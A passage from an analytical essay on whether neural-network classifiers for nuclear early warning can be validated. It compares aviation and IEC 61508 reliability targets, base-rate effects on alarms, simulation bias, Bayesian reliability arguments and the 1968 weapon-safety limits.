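| Representativeness | Measurable in peacetime but not for a major attack | No known mix of attacks to compare with |
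| Correct labels | Announcements, radar and debris can confirm most launches | "Nuclear attack" would be "no" every time, and leaders' intentions often stay secret |
| An independent test set | Can hold back whole missile types or launch sites | No real attack to hold back |
| A generalisation bound | Valid for the peacetime mix | Impossible for the rate of missed attacks |

A network trained to recognise nuclear attacks from recorded history could be right every time by always answering no. The 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm shows the difference between detecting a launch and recognising an attack. Russian radar crews detected a research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. The crews were right that something had been launched, and the mistake was to suspect that it might be an attack.

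If existing software failed to build a track from a launch, that launch would be missing from the archive, so the classifier would learn only from launches the older system could already detect. Several satellites might record the same launch, and all those recordings should go into the same data set, whether for training or testing. Holding back whole missile types from training would test how the classifier might handle a new weapon.

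Proportions matter even when every kind of example is present. Suppose the classifier misses 20 launches in 1,000 and gives a false alarm on one harmless track in 1,000. In a test set with equal numbers of launches and harmless tracks, 99.9% of its alarms would be correct. But in service, if only one track in 10,000 is a launch, a million tracks would produce 98 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% would be correct. Hawkins also advises against balancing the verification data the way the training data are balanced.

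An aircraft maker can deal with missing data by narrowing the domain. Daedalean excluded night landings, so pilots would have to land without its system at night. A warning authority could similarly restrict the classifier to single launches of familiar missiles, and the crew could use it on most days. But the crew would have to stop relying on it during a large attack, when they would most need help.

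### What simulated data can add

Simulation is the obvious way to fill the gaps. EASA allows synthetic examples to make up for incomplete or unrepresentative data, but for testing it prefers real data, with synthetic examples added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of safe flight.

EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks trained to reproduce another program. A high-fidelity model can supply all the test data for such a network, because the network only has to match that model. Recommended Cruise Level, which replaces a conventional algorithm, appears to be a surrogate model. The exception would not help the fusion tool, which has to be right about real attacks, because matching a simulator does not establish that.

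Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, measured how much simulation can help when real data have a gap. They trained networks to find runways using real daytime photographs, images from a commercial flight simulator, or both. They then tested the networks on real photographs of eight airports absent from the training data. The scores below, out of 100, reflect how well the networks found the runways and how closely they marked each runway's position.

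| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, half at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, using a method to reduce the differences between them | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Training with simulated images nearly tripled the score at night, although the best network still scored about 24 points lower at night than by day. The gain may not come entirely from the night images, because the simulated set also covered 199 airports and the real one only 19. Chigot and colleagues give no night scores for networks trained on simulated daytime images alone.

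They could measure the remaining gap because they had 200 real night photographs. Without those, a developer might have tested the network on more simulated images and obtained a misleadingly high score. *LARD* (2023), a runway data set built mainly from Google Earth images, provides separate tests for two possible weaknesses, and a network could pass one test and fail the other. The first uses synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data, and the second uses real footage of runways that were.

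A warning authority could run both tests for launches, by leaving some missile types out of the training data and by comparing simulated tracks with real ones, but it could not run the second test for nuclear attacks.

### A simulator's idea of an attack

To simulate an attack, someone has to decide how many missiles an opponent would fire, from where, in what order and with what attempts at deception. If those choices are wrong, a network trained on the simulation learns the errors.

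Suppose a simulator generates 10,000 attacks, each with at least 50 missiles, and 10,000 harmless situations, each with fewer than five. The fusion tool could learn to report an attack whenever it counts more than 20 missiles. It would score 100% on test data from the same simulator, but it would miss a real attack with five missiles. It might also report a nuclear attack during a large conventional one, such as Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024, which involved roughly 200 missiles.

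People also make assumptions about what an attack would look like. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983, judged the alarm false partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He was right, but the same reasoning could have led him to dismiss a small first strike. Petrov could explain his reasoning and his superiors could question it, which would be much harder to do with a network that had learned the same assumption from thousands of simulated attacks.

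More varied scenarios would help. They could include small attacks, conventional attacks and accidental launches, and separate teams could write them without seeing each other's work. But the teams might share the same training and intelligence reports, and an opponent who learned what the scenarios contained could choose a different plan. The teams also could not establish how often each scenario should appear. If they made half the examples attacks, the fusion tool's estimated probability of an attack would depend on that arbitrary choice.

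### Validating the physics separately

A defender of simulation could reply that engineers can validate a simulated attack in parts. They can use real launches to check the physics, including how brightly a rocket burns, how the atmosphere absorbs its light and how a satellite's detector responds. The scenario, meaning who launches what and when, is a separate part of the simulator.

For example, engineers with recordings of ten missile types could build the simulator from eight of them and simulate the tracks of the other two. They would compare the simulated and measured brightness at each moment, then run both tracks through the classifier and compare the scores. The second comparison is more important, because a difference that looks trivial to an engineer may change a network's output. If the measured track scores 0.95 and the simulated one 0.60, the simulator is not good enough, even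 if the brightness curves look almost the same.

This is a strong argument for the classifier, which scores one track at a time. If 200 missiles rise far enough apart, each should look much like a single launch, so engineers can simulate an attack by combining 200 validated tracks. The method is less reliable when missiles are so close together that the software confuses their tracks, or when the attack damages or blinds the satellites. Recordings of the 1991 submarine salvo, if they survive, could provide a check on closely spaced launches, though the satellites' sensors were older. Engineers could test other interactions in a laboratory by feeding artificial signals to a real detector.

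The argument does not apply to the fusion tool, which must judge the scenario. Even a perfect simulation of every rocket's exhaust would provide no evidence about when an opponent would attack. The authority could still use a fusion program to combine launch reports and calculate where the missiles would land. If the authority also wanted the program to judge whether an attack was under way, it would do better to write its assumptions as explicit rules that officers could read and challenge before a crisis.

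## Failure rates per flight hour and functions that are almost never used

An authority that wrote down all its assumptions about an attack would still have to decide how often its warning system may be wrong. Aviation regulators limit the probability of the worst failures to about one in a billion per flight hour. An hourly limit can apply to false alarms, which may occur at any time, but it does not suit missed attacks, which can happen only during an attack.

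### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators put the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, which gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all such hazards together. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

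1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The first number had some basis in accident records, and the older European guidance *AMJ25.1309* calls it "historical evidence". The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was only a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 300 could meet the limit for each and still have three times the intended risk.

The FAA treats the figure as one part of the evidence. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, unless it depends on extremely rare conditions or is physically implausible. A calculated rate below one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency uses numerical probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards, such as parts that wear out. This is consistent with DO-178C, which does not assign failure rates to software.

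### The same rate applied to nuclear war

A warning centre runs for 8,760 hours a year. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, it would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure each year, which seems negligible.

But the harm is far greater than in aviation. If an aircraft with 200 people on board flew continuously for a year, one failure condition at this rate would cause an average of 0.0018 deaths. If the failure instead started a war that killed 100 million people, the average would be about 880 deaths a year. Matching the aircraft's figure would require a rate 500,000 times lower, or two failures per million billion hours.

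This comparison assumes that every such failure leads to war, which is much too pessimistic if officers and leaders catch most false alarms. An analyst could multiply the rate by the fraction they fail to catch, but nobody has a reliable value for that fraction. The FAA currently doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, even for airline pilots, whose work is much easier to observe.

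Average deaths also leave out whether regulators can learn from accidents. After an air crash, investigators can find the cause and regulators can ground the fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under them and its other rules have proved acceptably safe in service. A nuclear authority could not use accidents to find out whether its limit was too high.

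Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early U.S. Defense Department study that assumed people would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes and similar disasters. The study recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs, close to the yearly figure above, and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* examines a report based on the same comparison, and Hellman says he does not necessarily agree with it. His caution is reasonable because governments choose how to build and store their weapons, whereas people cannot prevent earthquakes.

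### Separate measures for false alarms and missed attacks

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses different measures for functions that work all the time and functions that rarely operate. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) defines three types of function. A low-demand function acts only when called on, which happens no more than once a year. A typical example is an emergency valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high. A high-demand function also acts only when called on, but this happens more than once a year. A continuous function keeps equipment safe as part of normal operation.

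Engineers estimate the probability that a low-demand function will fail when called, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for the other two kinds of function. The standard divides both measures into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists in a customer guide.

| Level | Failures per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
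|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The columns match because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. With one demand a year, a function that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 will fail about once in 10,000 years. A function that fails once in 100 million hours will fail about once in 11,400 years.

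The warning classifier's false alarms need to be measured per hour, because sunlight reflecting off a cloud can trigger one at any time. If the classifier scores 200 harmless tracks an hour and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000, it will average one every five hours. That rate is 200 million times the aviation limit. An authority could therefore apply such a limit only to the whole warning process, including radar and the officers.

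A missed attack is a failure on demand, so it can happen only when there is an attack to detect. If no attack occurred for ten years, the classifier's hourly failure rate over those 87,600 hours would be zero even if it had been unplugged the whole time.

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains how to set the target for a low-demand function. Engineers start with the hazard rate they can tolerate and use the demand rate to work out the acceptable probability of failure:

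probability of failure on demand = tolerable hazard rate ÷ demand rate

If an authority could tolerate one undetected attack in 100,000 years and expected one attack a century, the classifier could miss one attack in 1,000. If it expected only one attack in 1,000 years, the classifier could miss one in 100. A lower estimate of attack frequency therefore permits a less reliable classifier, and no record of nuclear attacks exists to check that estimate.

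The FAA faces a similar difficulty with some evacuation equipment, including emergency lighting, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that the agency cannot determine the probability of one. It therefore exempts the relevant failures from its usual probability limits and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A nuclear authority could likewise limit the proportion of attacks missed, such as to one in 10,000, without estimating how likely an attack is.

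### Faults that wait for a demand

Low-demand functions can also fail without anyone noticing. An infrared detector might break, and operators might not find out until it fails to detect a missile months later. Aviation engineers call this a latent failure. Where a latent failure and one other failure would together be catastrophic, the FAA generally allows at most a one in 1,000 chance that the latent failure is already present.

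Regular checks can keep the probability of a latent hardware fault within this limit. In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails four times per million hours and has an exposure time of 1,000 hours. The probability of a latent fault can then reach 4 in 1,000, which is too high. Checking the part every 250 hours would reduce it to 1 in 1,000.

The warning centre could check its detectors in this way by sending them a test signal. But if the classifier's weights make it miss an unfamiliar missile, the flaw has been there since training. A daily check with familiar tracks would confirm that the computer was working but would never expose the flaw.

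### How likely an alarm is to be real

When real events are rare, most alarms can be false, as with the classifier's launch alarms, and attacks are far rarer than launches. Consider a warning centre that decides once an hour whether an attack is under way. The chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, or roughly one attack a century. The centre detects 99% of attacks and reports an attack by mistake in 0.1% of quiet hours, about nine times a year. Over a billion hours, the results would be:

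| Situation | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | 1,000 | 990 |
| No attack | 999,999,000 | About 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of about 1,001,000 alarms, or about 0.1%, are real. Detecting every attack would add only ten real alarms. To make an alarm as likely to be real as false, engineers would have to cut false alarms from one in 1,000 quiet hours to about one in a million.

A chance of 0.1% is still about a thousand times higher than before the alarm. That justifies waking senior officers and checking other sensors, but falls far short of justifying a launch.

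If radar is added as a second source, with the same error rates and independent errors, a matching radar report raises the chance of a real attack to about 50%. A third such source would raise it to 99.9%. If the errors are correlated, these figures are too high.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a crisis, leaders might put the chance at one in 1,000 for a given hour. A single alarm would then imply about a 50% chance of attack, even though the sensors would be no more accurate and false alarms just as frequent. Testing cannot show which starting estimate is right.

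The sensor fusion tool could take its starting probability of attack from its training examples. If half of those examples were attacks, the tool could report a 99.9% chance of attack. With the same error rates but a starting probability of one in a million per hour, the result would be 0.1%. The developers should therefore show officers the starting probability and how changing it affects the result.

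### Three billion hours without a failure

The aviation limit is far too low to confirm by testing. If a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, its chance of surviving *n* hours is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below a given limit, a tester must run the system without failure for long enough that a system failing at exactly that limit would have only a 5% chance of surviving. The hours required are about three divided by the limit, so a limit of one in a billion requires about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 342 years.

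In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined several possible ways around the problem. They considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than the aviation limit. They calculated that if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

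One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model. Testers fix each bug they find, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's probability of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

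Combining several versions of a program does not solve the problem either, because testers would have to show that the versions rarely fail together. In one of the paper's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably find no joint failure, and testers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

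Butler and Finelli saw two options, accepting a much weaker reliability requirement or giving up on proving reliability by experiment, and found neither appealing. Regulators have in effect chosen the second for complex software. The FAA lets developers use development assurance, such as the DO-178C process, when exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical.

### Fast tests for rare demands

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs but can process test inputs quickly. If it gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their very strict target would take only 16 days.

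Missed attacks seem to fit this exception. A tester would need about 30,000 failure-free demands to show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses no more than one launch in 10,000. At 22 milliseconds per test, the series would take 11 minutes.

Finding 30,000 suitable tests is difficult. The tests must be independent and match the mix of launches the classifier would face, and the tester must know the right answer to each. Two hundred missiles in one simulated attack would not count as 200 independent tests, because one wrong assumption in the simulation could affect them all.

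Real space launches are better evidence, but at 250 a year it would take 120 years to collect 30,000. About 300 launches, a little over a year's worth, would be enough for the more modest claim that the classifier misses no more than one in 100, provided it missed none of them. The claim would cover only similar launches in similar conditions.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can still put a useful number on reliability in at least some cases, though probably not all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such numbers, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The warning centre's false alarms are a good candidate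 for measurement. With nine a year, the authority could measure the rate reasonably well within a few years and investigate every case.

### What prior belief can add

Bayesian statistics can combine a program's test results with what engineers already believe about it. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) to assess how much confidence a period without failures justifies. They later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of less than one failure per billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

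Their argument is easiest to follow for an engineer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance that the program will survive another *s* hours is

t / (t + s)

If a program has run for 10,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 10,000 without failing, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a billion more. To conclude that it is more reliable than this, an engineer would need strong beliefs about its reliability before testing started, and would have to justify them.

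Later Bayesian work, some of it by the same two researchers, looked for beliefs that engineers could justify more easily. In one approach, reviewers estimate the probability that a program contains no faults. If they are 99% sure that it has none, they can make the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 1%. After any period without failures, the chance of a failure in the next equally long period is then at most about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 2 for the engineer who started with no opinion.

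Most of the improvement comes from the reviewers' 99% confidence, so the argument is only as good as their reasons for it. A short program with a mathematical proof might deserve that much confidence. Careful development at level A would also count in its favour.

The argument cannot work for the warning classifier alone, because everyone already expects it to misjudge some tracks. But it might work for the classifier combined with the short program of fixed rules about rocket physics. Suppose the centre reports a launch when either one detects it. If the rules program is perfect, the pair never misses a launch. If it is not, the most pessimistic assumption is that it fails whenever the classifier does. The probability that both miss a launch is then no greater than

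probability that the classifier misses it × probability that the rules program is imperfect

If the classifier misses 20 launches in 1,000 and reviewers are 99% sure that the rules program is perfect, the pair misses at most about one launch in 5,000 (2% × 1%). This calculation has a major advantage over multiplying the two programs' failure rates because it does not require their errors to be independent.

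However, "perfect" here means that the program detects every real missile. A program that followed its written rules without error would still miss a missile if an opponent built one that accelerated less than the rules allow for. Accepting a report from either program would also increase false alarms.

### The weapon-safety targets of 1968

American weapon designers set numerical targets as demanding as any in aviation, and had a better way to support them. In March 1968, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, issued limits on the probability that faulty components would cause a premature nuclear detonation. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces them:

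- In normal conditions, no more than one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, no more than one in a million per weapon for each accident or exposure.

The limits apply before the weapon receives its prearm signal, so, like the surety standards, they do not cover a launch that a president orders because of a false warning.

Walske's limits also ended confusion about what the probabilities covered. Weaver explains that some agencies had calculated the probability of a detonation after an accident, while others had included the chance of the accident itself. It was also unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, and to one year or a lifetime. Under Walske's accident limit, designers assume that the accident has happened, so they do not have to predict how often bombers will crash. Engineers similarly assume a demand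 when they measure a low-demand function.

The lifetime limit is about 260,000 times stricter than the aviation limit, assuming each weapon lasts 30 years. Over that period, a one-in-a-billion chance of detonation per weapon averages about four detonations per million billion weapon-hours.

Nobody could confirm such figures from the accident record. Weaver reports that a Sandia safety group that formed around the same time found too few accidents to calculate anything meaningful. The group then experimented on parts that were supposed to block electricity. In fires, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Impacts and stray electrical signals could force switches closed.

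The designers responded by relying on several simpler barriers, each easier to assess. According to Wolfgang, engineers would need tens or hundreds of thousands of copies of a part to verify a failure probability of one in a million, far more than they would ever build for the weapons. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 accidents have a combined failure probability of one in a million if they are independent. In normal conditions, three such barriers have a combined failure probability of one in a billion.

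A fire could defeat both barriers at once, so their failures are not always independent. Safety then depends instead on the weaklink failing before the barriers do, which Wolfgang calls the "thermal race".

The one-in-a-million figure is calculated and has not been checked by crash-testing millions of weapons. It is still more credible than a similar figure for a neural network. If a weaklink reliably fails at 250°C, engineers have good physical reasons to expect it to fail at 300°C, so a limited number of tests can support a claim about a wide range of fires. A neural network can give correct outputs for the tested inputs and still fail on inputs between them, as the toy collision-avoidance network showed.
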